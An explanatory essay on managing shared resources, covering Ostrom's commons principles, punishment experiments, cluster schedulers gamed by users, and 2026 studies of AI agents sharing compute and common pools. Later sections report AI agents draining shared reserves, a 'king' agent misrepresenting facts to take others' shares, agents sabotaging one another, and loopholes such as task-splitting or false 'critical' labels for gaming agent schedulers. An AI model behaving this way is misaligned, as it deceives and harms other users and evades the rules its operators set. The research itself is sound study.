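Her failed cases help fill that gap. Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, had a successful inshore fishery until the 1970s. The government then encouraged some fishers to build larger trawlers, and it rarely enforced a rule requiring trawlers to stay at least three miles from shore. The first trawlers made money and attracted more boats. The total catch stayed about the same while costs rose, until the fleet as a whole was spending more on fishing than it earned.

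A cooperative in Bodrum tried to mediate between small boats, trawlers and newcomers, but it had disappeared by 1983. About 400 fishers worked from the town at the time, competing with spear-fishers, sport fishers and charter boats that caught fish to feed tourists.

Further north, in the Bay of Izmir, 1,800 fishers supplied a city of more than a million people. The coastguard kept trawlers out of the bay, but overcrowding continued because the law required fishers to have licences but didn't limit how many were issued. Several cooperatives represented groups with conflicting interests, and none could make rules for the whole bay.

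Ostrom attributes these failures to several causes. The groups were large, and because their members used different equipment, almost any limit would have favoured some over others. They also had no easy way to negotiate a binding agreement. Fishers at Alanya, on Turkey's southern coast, had set up a rotation of fishing sites, and each could easily see if somebody had taken his place.

Rotation by itself doesn't prevent overuse. In one Sri Lankan fishery, fishers took turns at the best spots but couldn't enforce a rule against newcomers. They kept sharing the good and bad spots fairly while their incomes steadily declined.

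### Do the principles hold up in other places?

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 later studies and extracted 77 cases from the more detailed ones. For each case, they recorded whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. They split three of the principles into two parts each. Many cases lacked information on some principles, so the totals in the table differ between principles.

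| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear group of users | 31 of 39 (79%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| 1B. Clear resource boundaries | 22 of 31 (71%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 2B. Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 3. Collective choice | 20 of 27 (74%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
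| 4A. Monitors present | 32 of 42 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| 4B. Monitors answer to users | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| 6. Conflict resolution | 26 of 34 (76%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 7. Right to organise | 28 of 41 (68%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 8. Nested organisation | 27 of 40 (68%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

Each principle was associated with success, and the association was strongest for having monitors who answer to the users. Two forests in Nepal suggest why this accountability might matter. In one, the villagers hired, paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers had no part in supervising them, and overcutting was becoming a problem.

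The evidence for graduated sanctions was weaker, though a scale of penalties may do little if nobody applies it. Three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra had such a scale for their forests, but only the successful one enforced it strictly.

The figures can't show that the principles caused the successes. Cox and colleagues relied on the judgements of the original researchers, who may have looked harder for good institutions in places that were doing well. Causation can also run the other way. A study of 95 Indian forest communities found that those with guards had forests in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forests were in trouble. The Swiss cantons with high crime and high police spending pose the same problem.

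The review left five of the principles unchanged and split each of the other three in two. It divided the principle on boundaries into one for the user group and one for the resource, and the principle on rules into one about fitting local conditions and one about balancing benefits with contributions. It also divided monitoring into watching the users and watching the resource. Both kinds of monitoring matter because a village can count every cow correctly and still ruin its pasture if nobody checks the grass.

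Critics object most often to the first principle. Herders in the African Sahel, for example, negotiate access to one another's land as conditions change, and some areas belong to several groups at once. These critics think fixed boundaries would be too rigid, though they don't recommend open access. Others doubt that close-knit communities need formal sanctions. In the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe, people preferred to spend time reaching agreement about water rather than set up penalties. Cox and colleagues accept that the list is incomplete and treat the principles as features that make success more likely but don't guarantee it.

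### From irrigation canals to groups in general

Wilson, Ostrom and Cox (2013), in *Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups*, argue that the principles apply to almost any group whose members need to work together. They base this on the conflict between selection within groups and selection among groups. The principles make it harder for members to get ahead by exploiting one another, so members gain mainly when the whole group does well.

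If benefits match contributions, nobody gets ahead by contributing less. When a task can't be divided equally, such as a dangerous job that only one person can do, drawing straws gives every member the same chance of having to do it. Collective decisions and fair ways of settling disputes make it harder for a few members to write the rules in their own favour. Monitoring and sanctions deal with those who still try to cheat.

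The principles are less necessary among close relatives or trusted friends, which fits the biological evidence that clones have little to gain from policing. They also matter less in an emergency, when cooperation brings huge benefits and cheating brings almost none. So a group can cooperate well without any visible enforcement.

Wilson and colleagues distinguish a principle from the many ways to put it into practice. Ostrom first tried to link success to particular rules but found no pattern. A group might monitor its members by hiring a guard, taking turns or installing cameras. If each method works somewhere, no single method will be strongly associated with success, even though monitoring in general is.

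Their evidence from outside natural resources comes mainly from schools. In the Good Behavior Game, young children agree on what counts as good behaviour, and teams that keep misbehaviour below a limit win small rewards. In a randomised trial in Baltimore, children who played the game in their first two years of school were less likely to be suspended by the sixth grade and more likely to finish high school. The trial is only indirect evidence for Ostrom's principles, because it began in the 1980s, before she published them, and the game also uses prizes and competition between teams.

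The Regents Academy in Binghamton, New York, is a closer test because its founders planned it around the principles. It admitted teenagers who had failed at least three classes in the previous year, and a randomised trial compared them with similar students. By the end of the year, the academy's students did about as well in state exams as the district's average student. But they also had daily contact with every member of staff and lessons designed to be enjoyable, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from the principles.

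### Talking and punishing in the laboratory

Real communities adopt rules, guards and penalties together, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. Experimenters can introduce them one at a time.

In 1992 Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner gave groups of eight people tokens to divide between a safe investment and a common pool. The pool paid less per token as the group put more into it, just as each extra boat in a fishery reduces the other boats' catch. Without a way to coordinate, groups with plenty of tokens obtained only about 21% of the maximum gain from the pool.

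| What the participants could do | Share of the maximum gain | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine one another | 21% | – |
| Pay to fine one another, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk repeatedly, without fines | 73% | – |
| Talk once and choose to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

Fines without discussion reduced overuse, but they wasted so much money that the groups ended up worse off than without fines. Discussion worked much better, even though nothing forced participants to keep their promises. Groups did best when they agreed on a plan and chose their own system of fines, which they then seldom had to use.

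Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested punishment among strangers in 2002. Each member of a group of four received 20 units of money and could contribute some to a joint project. All four members received 0.4 units for every unit contributed, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group gained 0.6. In one version, members could then see what the others had contributed and pay 1 unit to reduce someone else's earnings by 3. The groups changed after every round, so a punisher would not benefit if the person punished contributed more later.

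People punished anyway, and contributions rose. In the final round without punishment, about three-quarters of participants contributed 5 units or fewer. With punishment, more than three-quarters contributed at least 15. The experiment shows that many people will pay to punish a free rider even when they gain nothing material from it.

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities and published the results in 2008. When participants could punish each other, average contributions ranged from about 6 units out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. In some cities, participants often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which the researchers called antisocial punishment. Some of it may have been revenge for earlier fines. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weaker, and it could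 cancel the benefit of punishing free riders.

Marco Janssen and colleagues (2010) made the shared resource more realistic. Groups of five harvested tokens on a computer screen, and new tokens grew near those they left. Talking strongly increased what the groups earned, with or without punishment, but costly punishment alone did not. This agrees with the 1992 experiment, although the resource and how people used it were very different.

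### Do real communities rely on costly punishment?

Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepts that people in laboratories pay to punish free riders but doubts that this is how cooperation survives elsewhere. An experiment can show how people feel about cheating without reproducing the institutions a village uses to deal with it.

One reason for doubt is that most experiments prevent retaliation. Participants are anonymous, and someone who is fined can't fine the punisher in return. In the few experiments that allowed retaliation, people avenged about a quarter of the punishments. Cooperation then fell to roughly the level found without punishment, and total earnings were among the lowest in games of this kind. Punishment also didn't raise cooperation significantly unless each unit spent on it took at least about three units from the target.

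Evidence from small societies also suggests that people avoid punishing others in ways that would do themselves much harm. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana. Of these, 8% had bad consequences for the punishers, by a broad definition that included damaged friendships. Physical confrontation occurred in only 2% and never caused serious injury. The Hadza of East Africa told another researcher that they usually deal with stingy or lazy people by moving away from them.

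When a group punishes someone together, the burden on each member can be small, as in the model of coordinated punishment by Boyd and colleagues. A case from the 1950s illustrates this. Mbuti hunters in central Congo caught animals by placing their nets in a long arc while others drove the game towards them. A man named Cephu secretly moved his net in front of the rest and caught the first animal. The others found out, mocked him and called a meeting, where one of them quietly suggested that he leave. Cephu's own small band couldn't hunt effectively by itself, so he apologised and gave up his meat. The others ate it, and one of them later took food to Cephu's family.

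Larger communities often paid their enforcers. The economist Marco Casari studied more than 200 villages in the Trentino region of northern Italy that adopted written charters between about 1200 and 1800 to protect their common pastures. Under the charters, guards received a third of each fine, and residents who reported offences received similar rewards. The charters also barred members from selling their grazing rights and required more than a simple majority to admit a newcomer, so members expected to deal with one another, and with one another's children, for a long time.

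Most of the fines in Trentino fell on outsiders. Members may have rarely broken the rules, or neighbours may have dealt with one another through gossip and reproach, but there is no way to tell which from the records.

Guala makes a strong case that communities don't depend on individuals who punish others at a loss to themselves. Long-lasting institutions mostly share the burden of punishing, compensate people for it or keep it very small. He admits that his evidence is much less precise about how small, because anthropologists have rarely measured what punishers gain and lose. Paying a guard from fines also doesn't explain who did the work of creating the post. Laboratory games that provide a ready-made system of fines leave out the work of setting up an institution.

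### What these arrangements depend on

The communities Ostrom studied had stable populations. Families farmed the same plots year after year and expected their grandchildren to inherit them. In the Japanese villages, rights belonged to households, and a household could not divide in two without the village's permission. This prevented identity splitting, in which one party poses as several members to collect several shares. Each household received one share whatever its size, so large families had no advantage.

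When membership is stable, people also deal with each other repeatedly. A farmer who cheats his neighbour at the canal this month will need that neighbour's goodwill in later rotations. If he could leave with the water and join another canal under a new name, neither his reputation nor penalties that rise with each offence would restrain him.

Users could also usually see what others were taking. Cows are easy to count, and an open gate on a canal is hard to hide. Closing a Japanese mountain for most of the year made enforcement simpler, because a guard who found someone there didn't have to work out how much that person had taken. Groundwater is harder to observe. Around Los Angeles, users of several underground basins negotiated limits on pumping, but similar efforts failed in San Bernardino County, which has 15 basins. People there couldn't agree on whether they were sharing one underground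 river or several supplies.

Finally, a small fine or a loss of standing has to matter to the person who suffers it. Some critics whom Cox and colleagues discuss consider this more fundamental than the principles. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argue that Ostrom's successful cases were all communities of "mutually vulnerable actors", meaning people who could each be hurt by losing the others' cooperation. Cephu gave way because his band couldn't hunt alone. People with other sources of income depend less on a shared resource and on the neighbours who use it. Among 48 irrigation communities in southern India, those with closer ties to towns and markets generally cooperated less.

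## How do shared computers ration their users, and how have users beaten the rules?

People who share a computing cluster rarely see what the others are running, whereas a farmer in Valencia could watch his neighbour's irrigation gate. The scheduler decides whose jobs run and when, so it both sets the turns and enforces them.

The simplest rule is first come, first served, but it rewards hogging, because a user's share of the machine depends on how many jobs they have queued. If someone submits 100 ten-minute jobs to a single processor just before a colleague submits a one-minute job, the colleague waits 16 hours and 40 minutes. If two users always have work waiting, their jobs are equally long, and one submits nine times as many as the other, that user gets 90% of the machine. Everyone then has a reason to submit more jobs, and to submit them before they need the results. A scheduler that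 takes turns between users instead of jobs removes this advantage, and the colleague in the first example would wait ten minutes at most.

A long job can also delay short ones even when nobody is trying to take more than their share. *Maestro* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in teams of AI agents, where one agent's long reasoning step holds up the short steps queued behind it. Moving the short steps to the front is difficult because nobody knows how long a model's answer will be until it is finished.

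### Quotas, fair shares and lotteries

Storage systems have quotas so that no user can fill all the disks, "even by accident" (*Quota Enforcement for High-Performance Distributed Storage Systems*, 2007). Enforcing them is hard on large systems because many machines allocate space at the same time. If a user with 1 GB left requests 1 GB from each of ten machines at once, each may find that 1 GB is still available and allocate it.

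Quotas also waste capacity. If ten users each have a fixed tenth of the processors and only two of them are working, 80% of the machine sits idle.

Max-min fairness avoids this waste by starting from equal shares and dividing what some users don't want among the rest. Suppose three users want 20%, 50% and 60% of a machine. Equal shares would be a third each, but the first user takes only 20%, so the other two split the remaining 80% and get 40% each. The method is called max-min because it makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

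Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues point out in *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* that max-min fairness is strategy-proof, meaning that no user gains by misreporting their needs. The user who wanted 50% and got 40% would still get 40% after claiming to need 90%. The user who wanted 20% could get a third of the machine by claiming more, but would have no use for the extra. Under a rule that divides the machine in proportion to requests, the user who wants 50% would get about 38% by telling the truth and about 56% by asking for twice as much.

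Padding harms other users even under max-min fairness. If the first user asks for a third and leaves part of it idle, the other two each drop from 40% to 33%. A strategy-proof rule removes the reason to pad a request on purpose, but people also pad because they don't know what their jobs will need. According to *UBIS Utilization aware cluster scheduling*, users often accept the default, guess high, or copy the settings of a job that worked. The paper reports that during one week on a 2,200-machine cluster at Yahoo, processor and memory use stayed below 50% even when users had reserved the whole cluster.

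Some users should get more than others, so schedulers often give each one a weight. In 1994 Carl Waldspurger and William Weihl proposed a simple way to do this, called lottery scheduling. Each program holds tickets, and the scheduler draws one at random for every short slice of processor time. A program with a quarter of the tickets wins a quarter of the slices on average. As in fair meiosis, it can't improve its odds by competing harder. It should win 25 of 100 draws, give or take about 4, and 2,500 of 10,000 draws, give or take about 43, so its share soon gets very close to a quarter.

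Waldspurger and Weihl also let each user issue tickets in a private currency, backed by a fixed number of the system's own tickets. If a user starts more programs and issues tickets to all of them, each of that user's tickets becomes worth less, and the other users' shares stay the same.

### Charging for computer time

Fixed weights don't reflect how urgent each user's work is. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* gives the example of Alice, who has twice Bob's weight because she must process twice as many queries. This works well if her work is always more important than his. But when Alice is running a routine test and Bob has a deadline, the scheduler still gives her two-thirds of the machine, and she has no reason to give any of it up.

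One way to ration a shared computer is to charge for time on it. In 1968 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on a computer at Harvard University. Users bid for hours in an artificial currency, and more important projects received larger budgets. The price rose and fell with demand, so users whose work could wait had a reason to run it when demand was low.

With an artificial currency, somebody still has to decide how much each user gets, and charging real money favours the users who have the most. Setting prices directly is also hard, because the right price for memory depends on how many other users need it that day. Economists usually recommend giving everyone an equal share of each resource and letting them trade, but users can exploit that method by lying about what they need.

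### Sharing processors and memory together

It isn't obvious what an equal share means when one user's jobs mainly need processors and another's mainly need memory. In 2011, Ghodsi and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness. A user's dominant resource is the one it holds the largest fraction of, and that fraction is its dominant share. The rule applies max-min fairness to these dominant shares.

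In one example, a cluster has 9 processors (CPUs) and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, or 11% of the CPUs and 22% of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, or 33% of the CPUs and 6% of the memory, so B's dominant resource is CPUs. The scheduler repeatedly starts a task for whichever user has the smaller share of their dominant resource.

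| Task started for | A's dominant share (memory) | B's dominant share (CPUs) | CPUs in use | Memory in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0% | 33% | 3 | 1 GB |
| A | 22% | 33% | 4 | 5 GB |
| A | 44% | 33% | 5 | 9 GB |
| B | 44% | 67% | 8 | 10 GB |
| A | 67% | 67% | 9 | 14 GB |

The processors are now full. A is running three tasks and B two, and each has two-thirds of the cluster's supply of the resource it needs most. Both are running more tasks than they could with half the cluster each, which would be enough for 2.25 of A's tasks and 1.5 of B's.

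Suppose B lies and says that each task needs 2 GB instead of 1. Its dominant resource is still processors, so it still gets two tasks. If it claims 5 GB, the memory runs out before the processors do, and B gets only enough processors for about 1.6 tasks. If B exaggerates its need for processors, each task adds more to its dominant share, so the scheduler starts fewer of them. The rule is strategy-proof because B would need a larger share of its true dominant resource to run more tasks, and it can't get one by lying.

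Under the economists' trading method, by contrast, B gains by lying. With honest claims, B gets 55% of the processors, enough for 1.64 tasks. When B claims to need 2 GB per task, its share rises to 60%, enough for 1.8 tasks. The lie works because the method is meant to use up every resource, and the memory B claims to need counts toward that.

Dominant resource fairness protects against false claims about what a task needs. It has no measure of whether the task is worth running, and its basic form doesn't count past use, so someone who fills the cluster every day is treated the same as someone who needs it once a month. Later versions track past use and give occasional users priority.

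### How users gamed weaker rules

Operators of large clusters told Ghodsi and colleagues about users who manipulated the schedulers. One company ran jobs in two phases, map and reduce, with a separate quota for each. Some users noticed that the map quota was tighter, so they rewrote their programs to do the map work during the reduce phase. A search company offered dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, for example 80% of the time, so users added loops that did nothing except occupy the processor.

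The second trick created waste under a rule that the company had introduced to prevent it. The rule measured how busy a machine was, and users found they could make a machine busy without doing any work. A scheduler that only tries to fill the cluster has a similar weakness. If two users have identical tasks and one claims to need twice as many processors per task, the scheduler gives priority to that user's tasks because they appear to fill the cluster better.

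### BitTyrant and the limits of tit-for-tat

BitTorrent, a system for distributing large files, has no central scheduler. Everyone downloading a file also uploads pieces of it to others, and each user's program (a peer) chooses which other peers to send data to. Every ten seconds, it picks those that have recently sent it data fastest and divides its upload capacity equally among them. This is a form of tit-for-tat, in which each side copies the other's last move. A peer also sends data to a few others chosen at random, so that newcomers with nothing to trade can get started.

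*Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, 2007) showed that tit-for-tat, which many people believed made the system robust against free riders, still left a lot to exploit. A peer had to send about 14 KB per second to be among those another peer served, but it gained little by sending faster. In the paper's model, a peer sending 100 KB per second over each connection could cut this to 15 and lower its chance of getting data back by only 1%. Cutting it further, from 15 to 10, would lower the chance by about 40%. Peers with fast connections were therefore giving away most of what they sent.

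The researchers built a program called BitTyrant to take advantage of this. It estimates how much it must send each peer to get data back and how much it will get, then uploads first to the peers that return the most for what they receive, until its upload capacity runs out. If a peer keeps reciprocating for three rounds, BitTyrant sends it 10% less, and if the peer stops, BitTyrant sends 20% more. The program complies with the BitTorrent protocol because the protocol doesn't specify how much to send to whom.

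In tests with 114 real groups of downloaders, BitTyrant was typically 1.72 times as fast (the median) as an ordinary BitTorrent program with the same upload limit. A quarter of its downloads finished in half the ordinary program's time or less.

Next, they tested what would happen if everyone switched to BitTyrant, using 350 machines in a research network. When all the peers used BitTyrant but still gave away their spare capacity, downloads became faster on average, because the program put fast peers' capacity to use sooner. But BitTyrant can detect when further uploading no longer helps its owner. When the fast peers stopped at that point, the average download time for a slow peer rose from 314 to 733 seconds. The time for a peer with a capacity of 100 KB per second rose from 108 to 190 seconds. This was a tragedy of the commons, because each user still did better with BitTyrant than with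 the ordinary program, whatever the others did.

Piatek and colleagues concluded that BitTorrent worked well mainly because most people didn't modify the software to cheat. Fast peers had unknowingly been giving slow ones more than they got back, and tit-for-tat gave them no reason to continue.

### What is a fair share for an AI agent?

A scheduler that treats every call to a model alike can still delay some tasks far more than others. Asking a chatbot one question takes one call, while an agent may make hundreds, one after another. A five-second wait before each call hardly matters to the person asking the question, but it adds 25 minutes to a task with 300 calls in a row.

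Counting tokens doesn't solve the problem either. In *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) served 32 requests at a time and increased the text the model had to take into account for each request from about 4,000 tokens to about 123,000. For two of the three models tested, each new token then took 2.7 to 3.8 times as long. An agent deep into a long task can therefore load the machine much more heavily than a new one that writes the same number of tokens, and it slows down every request the machine is processing alongside its own.

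Lee and colleagues instead measure slowdown, which is the time an agent spends waiting for and receiving the model's answers, divided by the time the same calls would take on an otherwise idle machine. Time spent running tools doesn't count. They then adjust for how busy the system is to get a normalised slowdown, which is 1 when a task gets exactly its fair share. Suppose eight tasks constantly compete for four workers, each a running copy of the model. Each task's fair share is half a worker, so model calls that would take 10 minutes on an idle machine should take 20. If they do, the task's slowdown is 2 and its normalised slowdown is 1. If they take 60 minutes, the figures are 6 and 3.

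A task may start sub-agents to work on parts of the problem. If one of the eight tasks has four agents waiting for the model at once, they split its half of a worker, so each gets an eighth of a worker. Starting more sub-agents therefore doesn't get a task a larger share when capacity is scarce, just as issuing more tickets in a private currency doesn't win more draws. However, the measure counts tasks, not their owners, so someone who splits one project into four tasks would get four shares, which resembles identity splitting.

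An efficient scheduler can be unfair. A model stores intermediate results for the text it has already read, and keeping them in memory while an agent runs a tool avoids recomputing them. In one test with 100 recorded agent sessions, keeping these results lowered the median normalised slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0. But it also blocked agents waiting for memory, and the 99th percentile slowdown, the level that only the worst-treated 1% exceeded, rose from 6.6 to 10.7.

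Lee and colleagues built a scheduler called Duru that first serves the agents furthest behind their fair share. Once a waiting agent has fallen behind, Duru can admit it even when the memory budget is full. On average across 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, Duru lowered the 99th percentile by 44%, while the system did 92% to 127% as much work as it did under the comparison scheduler. In one of the 15, fairness got worse because some agents repeatedly got stuck behind others giving the model long texts to read.

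### What happened when agents ran without coordination?

*HiveMind* describes an April 2026 test in which 11 coding agents started at once on a single account with a model provider. Three crashed when their connections failed, each after using about 45,000 tokens. The other eight happened to make their calls at different moments. The provider had enough capacity to serve all 11 one after another, and the paper argues that starting them five seconds apart would have prevented the crashes.

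HiveMind is a program that sits between the agents and the provider. It limits how many calls are in progress, raising the limit gradually while answers arrive promptly and halving it after an error. It also repeats failed calls, so that a failed call delays an agent instead of stopping it. In tests with a simulated provider, five agents could run without HiveMind. With ten or more, between 72% and 100% of uncoordinated agents failed, compared with 0% to 18% under HiveMind. Repeating failed calls made the most difference, and when HiveMind only limited simultaneous calls, 82% of agents still failed.

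These tests probably exaggerate how often agents fail without a scheduler. A simulated agent stopped at the first error it couldn't recover from. In the simulation of the original incident, about 73% of uncoordinated agents failed, compared with only 27% in the real incident.

In *ToolSched*, Zou, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested real agents on a shared computer with only 4 GB of memory, running 75 tasks in three ways. Each agent states how much memory, processor time and disk access a command will need, and the scheduler holds the command back until there is room. The agent doesn't notice because it can't tell a delayed command from a slow one. The scheduler also adjusts new claims by comparing past claims with what commands actually used.

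| How the agents shared the computer | Tasks completed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| No scheduler | 64 of 75 | 3,392 seconds |
| Each task reserves the most it will ever need | 75 of 75 | 6,837 seconds |
| ToolSched | 75 of 75 | 3,254 seconds |

Reserving each task's maximum prevented every failure but took twice as long, because most tasks need their maximum only briefly. ToolSched prevented the failures without that delay.

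In *AgentRM*, Jianshu She (2026) collected complaints from users of popular agent software. In one case, background tasks took all the available slots and kept a user's message waiting for more than six hours. In another, agents kept their slots for 11 minutes after finishing their work. In a third, a faulty loop made so many calls that the provider restricted every agent on the system, including those that hadn't made the excess calls.

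AgentRM puts users' messages ahead of background work and removes tasks that hang. In a simulation of heavy load, with 280 requests from ten agents, it was compared with first come, first served. It cut the number of tasks that hung and blocked a slot from 29 to 7, and the 95th percentile of response times from 640 to 323 seconds. But 269 of the 280 requests still took more than 30 seconds too long, compared with 277 before. The larger improvements in the paper's summary, including an 86% cut in response times, match a scenario in which 30% of requests hang. The simulation assumes that half of the hung requests succeed when AgentRM retries them.

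### Accidents and strategies

These incidents could have happened without any agent exploiting the others. The 11 coding agents collided because each one ran as if it were alone, and the three that died gained nothing from the collision. Zou and colleagues note that people who share a computer usually notice when it is overloaded and can talk to each other about it. An agent confined to its own part of the system has no information about the others. It may respond to a failure by retrying repeatedly, which makes the overload worse.

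Accidental overload and strategic over-use respond differently to a scheduler. When overload is accidental, better timing can leave every member better off, as it did with ToolSched, and nobody has a reason to resist it. A strategic user gains from taking too much and will look for a way around any new rule, as the users with the tight map quota did. One way to tell the two problems apart is to change the rule. Accidental overload should ease once the timing improves, while strategic over-use should shift to whatever the new rule still allows.

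The agent schedulers of 2026 have mostly dealt with accidental problems rather than agents trying to game them. HiveMind and AgentRM ran simulated agents, Duru replayed recorded sessions, and the agents using ToolSched were only trying to complete their tasks. Some of the designs have obvious loopholes. AgentRM moves a task to a lower-priority queue after it has run for a while, so an agent could keep its priority by splitting a long task into short ones. HiveMind serves tasks marked critical first, which works only if agents can't apply that label freely.

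ToolSched relies on agents' own estimates of their needs, but it has some protection against false claims. If agents exaggerate every request by the same factor, its corrections cancel the exaggeration. An agent that understates its memory needs may get to run sooner. But if memory then runs out, ToolSched stops the command that has most exceeded its stated needs, relative to how long it has been running, and requeues it with at least double the original estimate. Zou and colleagues designed this rule to handle bad guesses, but it would also make lying riskier.

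## What do AI agents do with shared resources when little restrains them?

Groups of AI agents often overuse a shared resource even when restraint would leave them all better off. In a 2024 simulation, most language models emptied a lake of fish within two months. Newer models can manage a simple shared resource, but experiments in 2026 still ended with drained energy reserves, a queue flooded with millions of requests, and agents sabotaging one another's work.

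Overuse of this sort has at least four possible causes. An agent may not foresee how its own use will affect the supply. Copies of one model may reason identically and all make the same choice at once. An agent may pursue the goal its user assigned without regard for anyone else. Or it may plan how to get more than its share, taking into account what others will do or notice. The cause matters because better information might correct poor foresight but can make crowding by identical copies worse.

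### Five agents and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put five copies of a language model in charge of a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents decide privately how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses permanently.

Five agents can therefore each catch 10 tons every month. If each takes 20 tons, the lake is empty after one month, and each agent ends up with 20 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught in a year. Even a selfish agent has a reason to hold back if the others do.

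The simulation, called GovSim, also includes games about a pasture and a polluted river that use the same arithmetic. Each model played all three games five times.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average total taken per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
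| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0–1.8 | 20–24 |

Much of the overuse seems to come from poor foresight. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose an amount outside the group, no model chose a sustainable one more than about 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer. The resource lasted four months longer on average when each agent's memory included a sentence stating how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. Piatti and colleagues present this sentence as a way to make agents consider what would happen if everybody did the same, but it also gave agents the sustainable limit, so they no longer had to work it out.

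Discussion helped the four best models, which overused the resource 22% more without it. But when a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents that had already had three months to agree on a norm, the share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53% to 33%.

Newer models do well in a pool of this kind as long as the members are equals. In Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), GPT-5 sustained the resource for 12 rounds in all five runs and harvested it with perfect efficiency. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also survived every run, so this version is probably easier than GovSim. When one agent had a king's power over the pool and could misrepresent the facts, no GPT-5 group survived, and the groups lasted 2.8 rounds on average. The king took 59% of what the three other members had left in each round.

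### Draining an energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, looked for the point at which agents begin to overuse a renewable resource. Four copies of one model played households that each had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of spare electricity by day and needed 10 kWh at night. Each household could take the missing 2.75 kWh, or 11 kWh for the group, from a shared reserve that held up to 60 kWh. The reserve renewed fastest when half full and not at all when empty.

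The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted. They warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce everyone's future supply, but they didn't ask the agents to preserve the reserve. The agents couldn't communicate, and each could use less by switching off some of its demand. In the main experiment, the researchers varied only how fast the reserve renewed. The table gives the average amount by which the reserve fell short of half full.

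| Fastest renewal per round (demand is 11 kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

The agents maintained the reserve when renewal could keep up with demand, but all three models depleted it when renewal fell behind. At the slowest renewal rate, the reserve was effectively empty by the end of 29 of the 30 runs. Yet the gap between demand and renewal at the start was only 1.83 kWh a round, less than 5% of what the four households needed at night. The overuse hurt the agents themselves, since at least 93% of the electricity they had to get from the public grid came in the second half of the run.

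Self-interest alone is enough to ruin Hardin's pasture, but it doesn't explain these results. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues estimated how purely self-interested users would behave with the same reserve. Users who valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's preserved the reserve, while those who valued it at 90% drained it about as badly as the agents did. The agents therefore acted like impatient users, despite instructions to think of later rounds. The experiment can't show whether they planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve renews or failed to coordinate.

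At the slowest renewal rate, Gemini's shortfall dropped from 46% to 10% when the researchers set it to reason harder, but the other two models, GPT and Grok, did no better with more reasoning.

### Selfish strategies spread in large groups

Thousands of agents may share a hosted model without dealing with one another directly. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied large groups by having Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for simple games and turn them into code. Half of the instructions were for strategies that served the group, and half were for strategies that served the agent itself. Running the code instead of consulting a model in every round made it possible to test groups of up to 256 agents.

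In each of the 20 rounds of the common-pool game, each member takes a modest share or a double share, worth 2 and 4 units when the stock is full. If everyone always takes the modest share, the stock recovers completely after each round and each member ends with 40 units. If everyone takes the double share in the first round, each member gets 4 units and the stock never recovers.

When only one member takes double, the next round's stock falls by 16% in a group of four, but by less than 1% in a group of 64. That member immediately gains 2 extra units in either group, but the damage it does hurts it much less in the larger one.

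The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users with higher scores. Besides the common pool, the researchers used a public goods game, in which contributions double and everyone shares the proceeds, and a collective risk game, in which half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster. The results below are on a scale from 0%, the worst possible total, to 100%, the best.

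| Game | Result in groups of 4 | Result in groups of 64 | Users with group-serving instructions, groups of 4 | Users with group-serving instructions, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

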